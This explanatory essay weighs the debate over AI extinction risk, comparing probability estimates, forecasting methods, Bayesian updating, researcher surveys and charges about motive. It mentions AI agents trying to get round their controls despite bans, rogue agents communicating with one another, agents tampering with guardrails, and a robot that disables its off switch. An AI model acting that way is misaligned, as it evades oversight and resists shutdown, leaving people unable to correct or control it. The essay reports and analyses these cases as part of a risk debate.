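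Proponents can be just as evasive. When CNN asked Thomas Larsen whether he had any doubt that the present path leads to superintelligence, he said it would happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it". If superintelligence doesn't arrive, he can credit those steps. Bengio's forecast is easier to test. In 2023 he wrote that he used to argue, like LeCun, that people could not have written air safety rules before the Wright brothers flew, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. He cut his estimate for superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, and was 95 percent confident of the new range. If nobody has built such a system by 2043, he will clearly have been badly wrong.

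Ng does not appear to have said what would change his mind. He asked the proponents an open question and was dissatisfied with their answers, but he did not describe a satisfactory one in his Halloween letter. A few weeks later, though, he tried to talk GPT-4 into destroying humanity and took its refusals as a sign that such systems are safe. That only makes sense if the behaviour of present systems is evidence about the risk. If GPT-4's refusals lowered his estimate in 2023, the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 should have raised it, at least a little.

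## Can anyone put a probability on extinction?

At the Senate forum in 2023, Ng put the probability of extinction at one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger puts it above one in ten over a single decade. Spread evenly, Ng's figure comes to one in 100 million per decade, so Hubinger's is at least 10 million times as large. That gap is too big for both figures to be careful measurements of the same thing.

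### What the numbers refer to

Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is the one people quote most often, but they attach it to different events and time periods. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, gives it as a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* gives the same range for catastrophic harm, which most of humanity could survive. The German article *KI außer Kontrolle?* gives his estimate as 10 percent within a decade. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over thirty years is about 3.5 percent per decade, so the German article's figure implies almost three times as much risk per decade.

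Hinton told NDTV that his number was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that at an October 2026 briefing he described deniers who put the chance of extinction at zero, prophets of doom who put it at 99 percent, and reasonable people like himself who think it is significant. He added that his figure means people will probably be fine if they do the right thing.

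Hubinger's figure is more precisely defined, since it covers only the death of all humans. But the ">10%" in his post, which Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reproduces, gives a minimum but no maximum, so his estimate could be 11 percent or 50 percent. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that this is his personal view and that Anthropic has not adopted it.

LeCun tends to give a comparison instead of a number. By von Wendt's account of the Toronto debate, he thought an AI catastrophe about as likely as death by asteroid. He surely meant only that the risk is too small to bother with, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future at about one in a million over the next century. Taken literally, that would make LeCun's estimate ten times Ng's.

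### Where could a probability come from?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore all estimates of the probability of extinction. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability, or to forecasting as an academic exercise. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do because of a number has to explain that number to them, and it can do so only if the forecaster can explain it first.

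People ordinarily estimate a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Choosing the group always takes some judgment. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, they could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these involved a superintelligent machine.

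Deaths that AI has already caused are no better as a starting point. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are far too few to establish a trend. Any trend line would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would be based on present technology, and the proponents are worried about future systems.

A forecaster with no past cases can sometimes calculate a probability from a theory. The best example is asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often a huge one should arrive. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large it must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing the human brain does and assumed that a machine would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor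 consider these assumptions much shakier than the physics of asteroids. The assumptions also bear only on when capable machines might arrive, not on whether people would lose control of them.

Other researchers break the disaster into steps, guess a probability for each and multiply. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a contest essay, estimates about a 1.6 percent chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, compared with the range of 7 to 35 percent considered in the contest. Bates argues that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps are very uncertain, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

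The method matters because the same inputs can give very different answers. Suppose a disaster needs four things to go wrong, and each is either 90 percent likely or 10 percent likely, but nobody can tell which. The average for each is 50 percent, so the chance of all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. But in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, the four probabilities multiply to less than 1 percent. Most of the 6 percent comes from the one combination in which every step is likely. Someone deciding how much to worry should use the 6 percent, because that combination is part of the risk, but "below 1 percent" is a truthful answer to the question of what the world is probably like. Both answers depend on the same guessed inputs.

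Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster with no cases to count and no theory to calculate from can only guess. Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to change one another's minds, with money offered for success. The median AI expert's final estimate was a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster's final estimate was 0.38 percent, and three quarters of superforecasters gave 1 percent or less. Few people had changed their estimates much. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found casual speculation that anyone might offer,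 such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

People can also interpret numbers like these very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the United States Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call people optimists only if their estimates were about a thousand times lower.

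One reader of their essay also objected that nobody says whether these probabilities allow for attempts to prevent the disaster. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a large asteroid is heading for Earth separately from the chance that people will deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. Hinton's remark that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing suggests that his figure already assumes some effort at prevention. If so, the risk of doing nothing is higher than his figure, and a successful safety programme would make the figure look too high.

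### Can forecasters prove their skill?

People often trust a forecaster who cannot explain a prediction but has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not justify trusting a forecast of extinction, and they support this with a calculation. An accurate forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. A cautious one does the same, except that they never give a figure below 1 percent, so they would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Both answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the calculation is of how many questions it would take for their scores to show who was better.

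The two forecasters differ only on the one question in a hundred whose true probability is below 1 percent, and even then by little. Under the logarithmic score, a common method based on the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, their average scores differ by roughly one ten-thousandth. Luck affects the scores much more than that, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so it takes about 10,000², or 100 million, questions to reveal the gap. Under the Brier score, which averages the squared errors, it takes about a trillion.

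Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster unsure whether the risk is one in a million or 1 percent therefore has a reason to lean towards the higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because of this incentive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation proves less than they think, because it mixes rare events with ordinary ones. A tester could instead look only at the questions on which a forecaster said 1 percent. If the true odds were one in a million, 300 such questions would almost certainly produce no event, but if 1 percent were right, the chance of no event would be only 5 percent. Testers can therefore check skill at forecasting rare events wherever there are hundreds of cases to ask about, such as dam failures or coups in stable countries.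 But someone who forecasts dam failures well may know nothing about superintelligence, and here their argument holds. They give the example of a forecaster with a fine record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year.

Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to them in August 2024 with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, which defends probabilities for such events as useful in general and sometimes for policy (Hickman, 2024). According to the Effective Altruism Forum's summary, she argues that these probabilities make people accountable, because anyone can track who keeps predicting AI progress correctly, and that they work alongside other tools such as scenario planning. Forecasters who give a number can be corrected, unlike those who give the vague warnings that Ng complained about.

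Narayanan and Kapoor agree with her about nearer questions. They think forecasts of AI milestones are worth having if the question is precise, though making it precise can make the answer less useful. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96 percent but thought policymakers could learn very little from it.

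The record on shorter-term questions so far gives little support to either side. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this about a 2 percent chance of happening by then, and the experts about 9 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that, if anyone must rely on these groups, the superforecasters deserve more trust, but on this question the superforecasters were further off. That is a reason to doubt their 0.38 percent estimate for extinction, which presumably depended in part on how fast they expected AI to improve. It is a weak one, since someone can badly underrate a machine's mathematics and still be right that people will keep control of it.

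Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but their argument cannot support this. Aryeh Englander objected in the comments on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He accepted their proposal that governments choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies should not also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case. That rule can settle what a government should do when it doesn't know the risk, but it is not evidence of how large the risk is.

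### What ten safe years would teach

Some of the forecasts have deadlines, so it may seem that people can simply wait and see. Suppose somebody finds two views equally believable. The worried view gives a 10 percent chance of extinction in the next ten years, and the calm view gives none. Ten years pass and everyone is alive. The calm view made this certain and the worried view made it 90 percent likely, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability of the worried view is now

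0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 47 percent

The probability of the worried view has fallen by less than three points. If that view predicts the same risk for every decade, it takes 21 decades without extinction to bring its probability below 10 percent. Some philosophers think even this small fall is too large, because nobody could have been around to observe an extinction.

Continued survival is much stronger evidence against extreme forecasts. If Hinton's prophet of doom expected extinction within ten years with 99 percent confidence, a single safe decade would lower the probability that the prophet was right from 50 percent to about 1 percent. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster by a given date therefore runs a real risk of being shown wrong, while someone who says 10 percent runs hardly any, however careful or careless the estimate.

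Testing predictions about earlier events is far more informative than waiting to see whether humanity survives. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that next year's agents will still try to get round their controls in sealed trials, despite an explicit ban, if the worried view is right, and a 20 percent chance if the calm view is right. If the agents behave, the probability of the worried view falls from 50 percent to 20 percent. If they behave again in a second trial on a different sort of task, it falls to about 6 percent. Survival alone would take more than 260 years to lower it that far. If the agents misbehave in both trials, it rises to 94 percent.

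The calculation works only if both sides commit to their 80 and 20 beforehand, and those numbers are guesses too. But forecasters make many guesses of this kind, and events soon show whose were better. The two sides must also expect different results from the trial. LeCun could accept that badly built agents will keep escaping and still expect people to keep control of well-built ones, in which case the trial should barely change his view. To test his view, researchers need a prediction on which he and the proponents differ, such as whether agents of his own design would tamper with their guardrails.

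### An infinite cost

Joelle Pineau, LeCun's colleague at Meta in 2023, thought the problem was instead how bad people assumed extinction would be. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes her as saying that people who fear extinction "have essentially put an infinite cost on that outcome". Once they do that, she said, "you can't have any rational discussions about any other outcomes".

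Her point can be put mathematically. People who compare policies often calculate expected harm by multiplying the harm of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If extinction is infinitely harmful, its expected harm is infinite whether its probability is 10 percent or one in a billion, so no finite harm, such as biased software or lost jobs, can outweigh it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should believe in God because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs every earthly loss.

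Treating extinction as an infinite loss doesn't help proponents either. If a safety programme cuts the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected loss is infinite both before and after, so there is no reason on this calculation to fund the programme. The expected loss from Ng's aliens is also infinite, so they would count as much as AI.

Few people need to claim that the cost is infinite, though. There are about 8.3 billion people alive. If the loss is their lives, each estimate of the risk becomes an ordinary number of expected deaths:

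| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 10 percent (the least Hubinger's figure allows, over a decade) | 830 million |
| 0.38 percent (the median superforecaster, by 2100) | about 32 million |
| 0.1 percent | 8.3 million |
| One in 10 million (Ng, over a century) | 830 |
| One in a billion | about 8 |

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. In expected deaths, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to about seven years of road accidents, and Ng's figure to about six hours. Comparisons like these make Pineau's rational discussion possible again, but it would be about which row of the table is right.

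Suppose a one-year halt to AI development would delay medicines that would have saved a million lives, and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. The halt would save more lives than it would lose if the risk were above about 0.12 percent. Hubinger's figure and the median superforecaster's are both above that threshold, and Ng's is far below it. The million lives and the one-tenth reduction are invented, and they affect the result as much as the probability does. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the risk, the halt would lead to more deaths at any probability.

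Pineau's objection has more force against people who also count everyone who might be born in future. Bostrom has calculated that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing those lives comes to 10 million expected deaths, more than the expected deaths from a 0.1 percent chance of losing everyone now alive. The loss is finite, but it behaves almost like an infinite one because hardly any probability is small enough to offset it. Hinton's argument does not depend on counting future generations. He told the *Guardian* that if people heard there was a 10 percent chance of a bus crashing, they wouldn't get on it.

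### Huang and Hinton

Hinton made the remark about the bus in a public quarrel with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use. In September 2026 Huang told CBS News there was a "0 per cent chance" that AI would end the world by 2030, and that the warnings were "not grounded in science", according to Eastern Eye's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance*. Later that month, on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast, he said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10 to 20 percent figure was unscientific too. Geo News (2026) quotes him as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

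Hinton replied in October, telling the *Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific, Constantin reports. He said that a few years earlier people had called it science fiction that rogue agents would learn to talk to one another, and now it had happened. In a CNN interview reported by Geo News, he argued that no one can work out reliable odds for an unprecedented technology, and hinted that Nvidia profits when AI develops quickly.

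Huang was right about the number's status, as Hinton had already admitted to NDTV. He could also point to Hinton's poor forecast in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Hospitals still need radiologists. The bus comparison also has a weakness, because a passenger who hears "10 percent" assumes that somebody has inspected the brakes or counted crashes on that route. If the figure were one experienced mechanic's gut feeling, many people would still wait for the next bus, but they would want to know what he had seen, and they might take the risk if they were on their way to hospital.

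Hinton's reply that nobody can calculate the risk undermines his own 10 percent as much as Huang's 0 percent. Huang's figure is somewhat easier to defend because it covers only the next four years, and it is much easier to be confident about those than about the century. Even so, no evidence can change a probability of exactly zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, so a person who starts at zero stays there whatever the agents do next. Huang probably meant "too small to matter", which is also an estimate and needs the same explanation he demanded from Hinton.

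The same goes for Ng's one in 10 million and LeCun's asteroid comparison. A very small probability needs more support than a moderate one, because it has to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. Bostrom has argued that this chance often accounts for most of the estimated probability of a rare disaster. If there is one chance in a thousand that Ng has misunderstood the problem, and the risk in that case is 1 percent, the possible misunderstanding adds one in 100,000, which is 100 times his estimate. Nobody can calculate the one in a thousand either, and the same reasoning would raise anyone's estimate of the chance of an alien invasion. The argument is a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities for AI risk, but it can't be used to calculate a larger one.

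## How many researchers agree, and do their interests matter?

One person's estimate of extinction risk may be mostly a guess, so another approach is to ask how many people in the field are worried at all. Ng did this in June 2023 in his letter *Existential Risk?*, citing Chris Manning, a Stanford professor who works on how computers process language. Manning thought that AI has a "large, quiet majority" who build useful software, think people can mitigate the risks and do not share the fears of the loud safety crowd. Ng gave no count, but several groups have surveyed researchers.

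### What researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the best-known of these surveys four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Replies came from 2,778 people, 15 percent of those with working addresses. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent was randomly assigned one of three questions. One group estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other two groups were asked about the same outcome, one with a narrower cause and the other with a deadline.

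| What the group estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause the outcome at any time | 1,321 | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10 percent | 19.4 percent |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 14.4 percent |

Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more.

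AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the question without a deadline or a narrower cause, the median rose from 5 to 10 percent and the mean from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. Opinion shifted less than the doubled median suggests, because most people answer such questions in round numbers, and the median can move from 5 to 10 when a few more people in every hundred choose the higher figure.

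Across all three questions, 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter gave 1 percent or less, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Smaller surveys have found similar results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey by a different team, in which the median researcher gave a 2 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing extinction. AI Impacts asked nearly the same question in 2023, and the median answer was 5 percent. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent or higher, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*,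 though a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

### Is there a quiet majority?

The surveys contradict Manning if he meant that most researchers think the danger too small to mention. His claim holds up better as a description of their main worries. In the 2024 round, 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words.

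Other answers from 2023 support him too. Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of respondents thought machines able to outdo people at every task were more likely to be good for humanity than bad. They also asked some respondents how much of people's concern about AI's future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

These answers do not contradict each other. A patient can expect an operation to go well, worry mostly about the bill, and still want to know that one in ten patients dies from it. Researchers also disagreed about policy despite sharing a concern. In 2024, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, but 34 percent would have felt most optimistic with faster progress, 34 percent with slower progress and 29 percent with the current pace.

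Proponents also overstate the survey results. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, as saying that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers gave a single estimate for extinction and permanent disempowerment together, so their answers don't show how much of the 10 percent belongs to each.

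### How far to trust the answers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the wording of the 2023 survey's questions promotes the idea of extinction. It also connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended its methods in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says that each respondent was asked two of four differently worded questions about extinction, and that the answers were similar.

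But all four questions mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so they could share the same bias. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The estimates were almost a million times lower when participants first saw examples of very unlikely events and their odds. Grace and colleagues expect trained researchers to be less easily swayed, and they probably are. Still, the answers to their own questions are not fully consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all of the ways combined, yet the group asked about loss of control gave a higher median and mean than the group asked about AI advances in general.

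The researchers who did not reply are a bigger unknown, since a majority that stays quiet in public might well ignore surveys too. Suppose 45 percent of those who replied in 2023 put the risk at 10 percent or more. If none of the 85 percent who did not reply would have put it that high, the true share was 0.15 × 45, or about 7 percent. If all of them would have, it was about 92 percent. Neither extreme is believable, because the invitations described the survey only vaguely and offered $50 for completing it, which gave people with no strong opinion a reason to reply. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of a skewed sample and found none that would change the results much. Even if the researchers who did not reply were only half as likely to put the risk at 10 percent or more, the share in the whole field would be about 26 percent.

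The AI Impacts surveys cannot show how likely extinction is, because knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting their effects. Respondents' forecasts of AI progress are also unsteady. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for when machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The 2023 answer also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who gave probabilities for set dates put the even chance 34 years away, while those who gave dates for set probabilities put it 17 years away. The 2024 round probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to, and it predates the attack on Hugging Face. The surveys can still show that the worry is common among people who publish AI research, so calling it a fringe belief is a mistake.

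### Do sceptics know the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), whose title uses researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe, Severin Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of the 111 who answered, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20 percent must therefore have agreed with both statements.

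Field also asked respondents how well they knew the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21 percent knew instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but his figures do not support this.) For scalable oversight, or ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the shares were 23 and 58 percent. More respondents, 47 percent, knew the alignment problem well or fairly well.

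In Field's survey, respondents who knew AI safety concepts were less sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

There are reasons to doubt that ignorance is the main cause of this skepticism. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so their worry may come before their knowledge. About a tenth of the respondents worked on AI safety, most of them recruited through the fellowship that funded Field's study, and their answers alone would strengthen the link between knowledge and worry. In a small experiment, Field also gave respondents one of four short passages at random, including one by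 Russell, and their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but it should have had some effect if ignorance were the main cause.

The explanation doesn't fit LeCun, who told Russell in 2019 that he understood the argument perfectly well. A sceptic could also apply it to worried researchers, because the most worried respondents in Field's survey knew slightly less than the others about machine learning techniques.

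### The charge of motive

Ng and LeCun also argue that commercial interests amplify the warnings. In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of extinction. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he expected this fear to lead to licences for developing AI, which would "crush innovation". He was accusing the companies of regulatory capture, in which large firms shape rules to suit themselves and shut out competitors. LeCun made the same charge on X at about that time, accusing Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for such rules and saying that Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark were giving them ammunition.

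The charge had some basis, since Altman had asked a Senate committee that May for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". If he is right, rules could target the clusters and leave small firms alone.

Hinton replied to Ng on Twitter that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat," and called this a data point that did not fit the conspiracy theory. His departure is good evidence of his own sincerity, but Ng had accused companies, and a company can profit from a fear that others sincerely hold. The economist Bruce Yandle described this pattern in 1983, using American laws against Sunday alcohol sales as an example. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors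 for a day.

Ng has also used a second theory of motive, which seems to conflict with the first. In his June 2023 letter, he cited an argument from *The Atlantic* that talk of doom is a decoy. He added that regulators who worry about AI launching nuclear weapons have less time for privacy and anti-trust rules, which would cost technology companies money. This theory is that companies spread fear to avoid regulation, rather than to obtain it. A firm might want some rules and not others, if licences kept out its rivals and privacy rules would have hurt its own business. But a theory that fits whatever the companies do is hard to test, and sceptics make the same complaint about claims of extinction risk.

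Ng repeated the accusation when the warnings resumed in September 2026, telling Bloomberg TV that "this wave of PR has kicked up again, for probably similar purposes", according to Asianet Newsable. In New Delhi a month later, he named publicity, regulatory capture and fundraising as motives. On fundraising, he said that a company claiming it could wipe out humanity convinces investors that its technology must be powerful, NDTV Profit reports. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, thought some of the alarm could be marketing before the companies' stock market debuts.

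Coxon had already denied this when he resigned, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). He claimed that executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private. If so, they were playing down the danger in public, whereas marketing would exaggerate it. Outsiders have only his word for what executives say in private. The surveys are better evidence against the marketing theory because thousands of researchers answered anonymously. Most of them probably work outside the companies Ng accuses, and they gain neither publicity nor investors by answering 10 percent.

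### LeCun and Amodei

LeCun's attack on Amodei was more personal. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the risks ever since GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. He added that Amodei left OpenAI because he was not going to have control there (NDTV, 2026). LeCun compared him to the Ottoman rulers who banned printing in Arabic, and called his approach "a new form of medieval obscurantism". The comparison is shaky, since printers in Ottoman Aleppo were producing Arabic books by 1706 and historians dispute some accounts of the ban.

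The quarrel is about open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Amodei told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that when a company releases a model this way, "it's entirely out of your hands", because the company can no longer monitor its use or withdraw access. He also said that open science does good in most fields and that the open models of the time posed limited risks. In July 2026 he said that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, but warned that more powerful ones could help people carry out cyber or biological attacks.

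Amodei's stated position is much milder than the one LeCun attributes to him, but LeCun still has reason to worry about its effects. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio led, found that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. A rule against releasing the weights of models above a certain level of ability would therefore soon apply to the strongest open models. Anthropic, which keeps its best models closed, would then face less cheap competition. The same report also found that users can remove safeguards more easily from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, so Amodei's concern can be justified even if his company would benefit from a rule based on it.

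### What the sceptics and proponents stand to gain

LeCun worked for Meta until the end of 2025. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so a law against releasing them would have damaged its strategy and helped rivals that kept their weights private. His present company, AMI Labs, develops world models as an alternative to large language models. LeCun argues that language models are a dead end and that his own design would be safe, and AMI Labs stands to gain if investors believe him.

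Ng runs AI Fund, which finances and helps build start-ups, and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to use AI. The start-ups would pay more if licensing reduced the supply of free models. His courses could also lose customers if students avoid AI for fear of causing extinction, as he said some were doing. But he also has an interest on the other side, because in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

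The proponents' interests are just as real. Hubinger works for Anthropic, and Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to sell and an institute that depends on donations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the non-profits that study existential risk as a small world, and mentions that Ajeya Cotra of METR is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. People who share friends, employers and funders can make one another more afraid even when they are all sincere.

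### When a motive matters

A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and expects a company's staff to warn of it 90 percent of the time if it is real and 30 percent of the time if it is not. A warning then triples the odds, which raises the probability to 25 percent. If the listener expects the staff to warn 90 percent of the time in either case, because warnings attract investors, a warning leaves the probability at 10 percent.

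If Ng is right about the companies' motives, people should ignore the companies' warnings, but the danger is no less likely. Likewise, a denial from someone who would profit from calm should be ignored, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Motives are a reason to discount both Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent and Ng's of one in 10 million, because neither man has published a calculation that others could check.

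A researcher's interests matter less when people can check the argument themselves. Russell argues that a robot told to fetch coffee gains by disabling its off switch, and LeCun replies that a penalty can outweigh the gain. Whether Russell is selling a book or LeCun owns Meta stock has no effect on whether either argument is correct. A motive may be a good reason to check an argument carefully, or to ask what the speaker has left out, but showing that the argument is wrong still requires finding a mistake in it.

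In many disputes, the argument is public but some of the evidence is not. On 5 November 2026 METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. But Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish called proprietary and useful to competitors. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, so outsiders have good reason to ask about its independence. If Anthropic published the figures, sceptics could work out the speed-up themselves, and METR's relationship with the company would matter much less.
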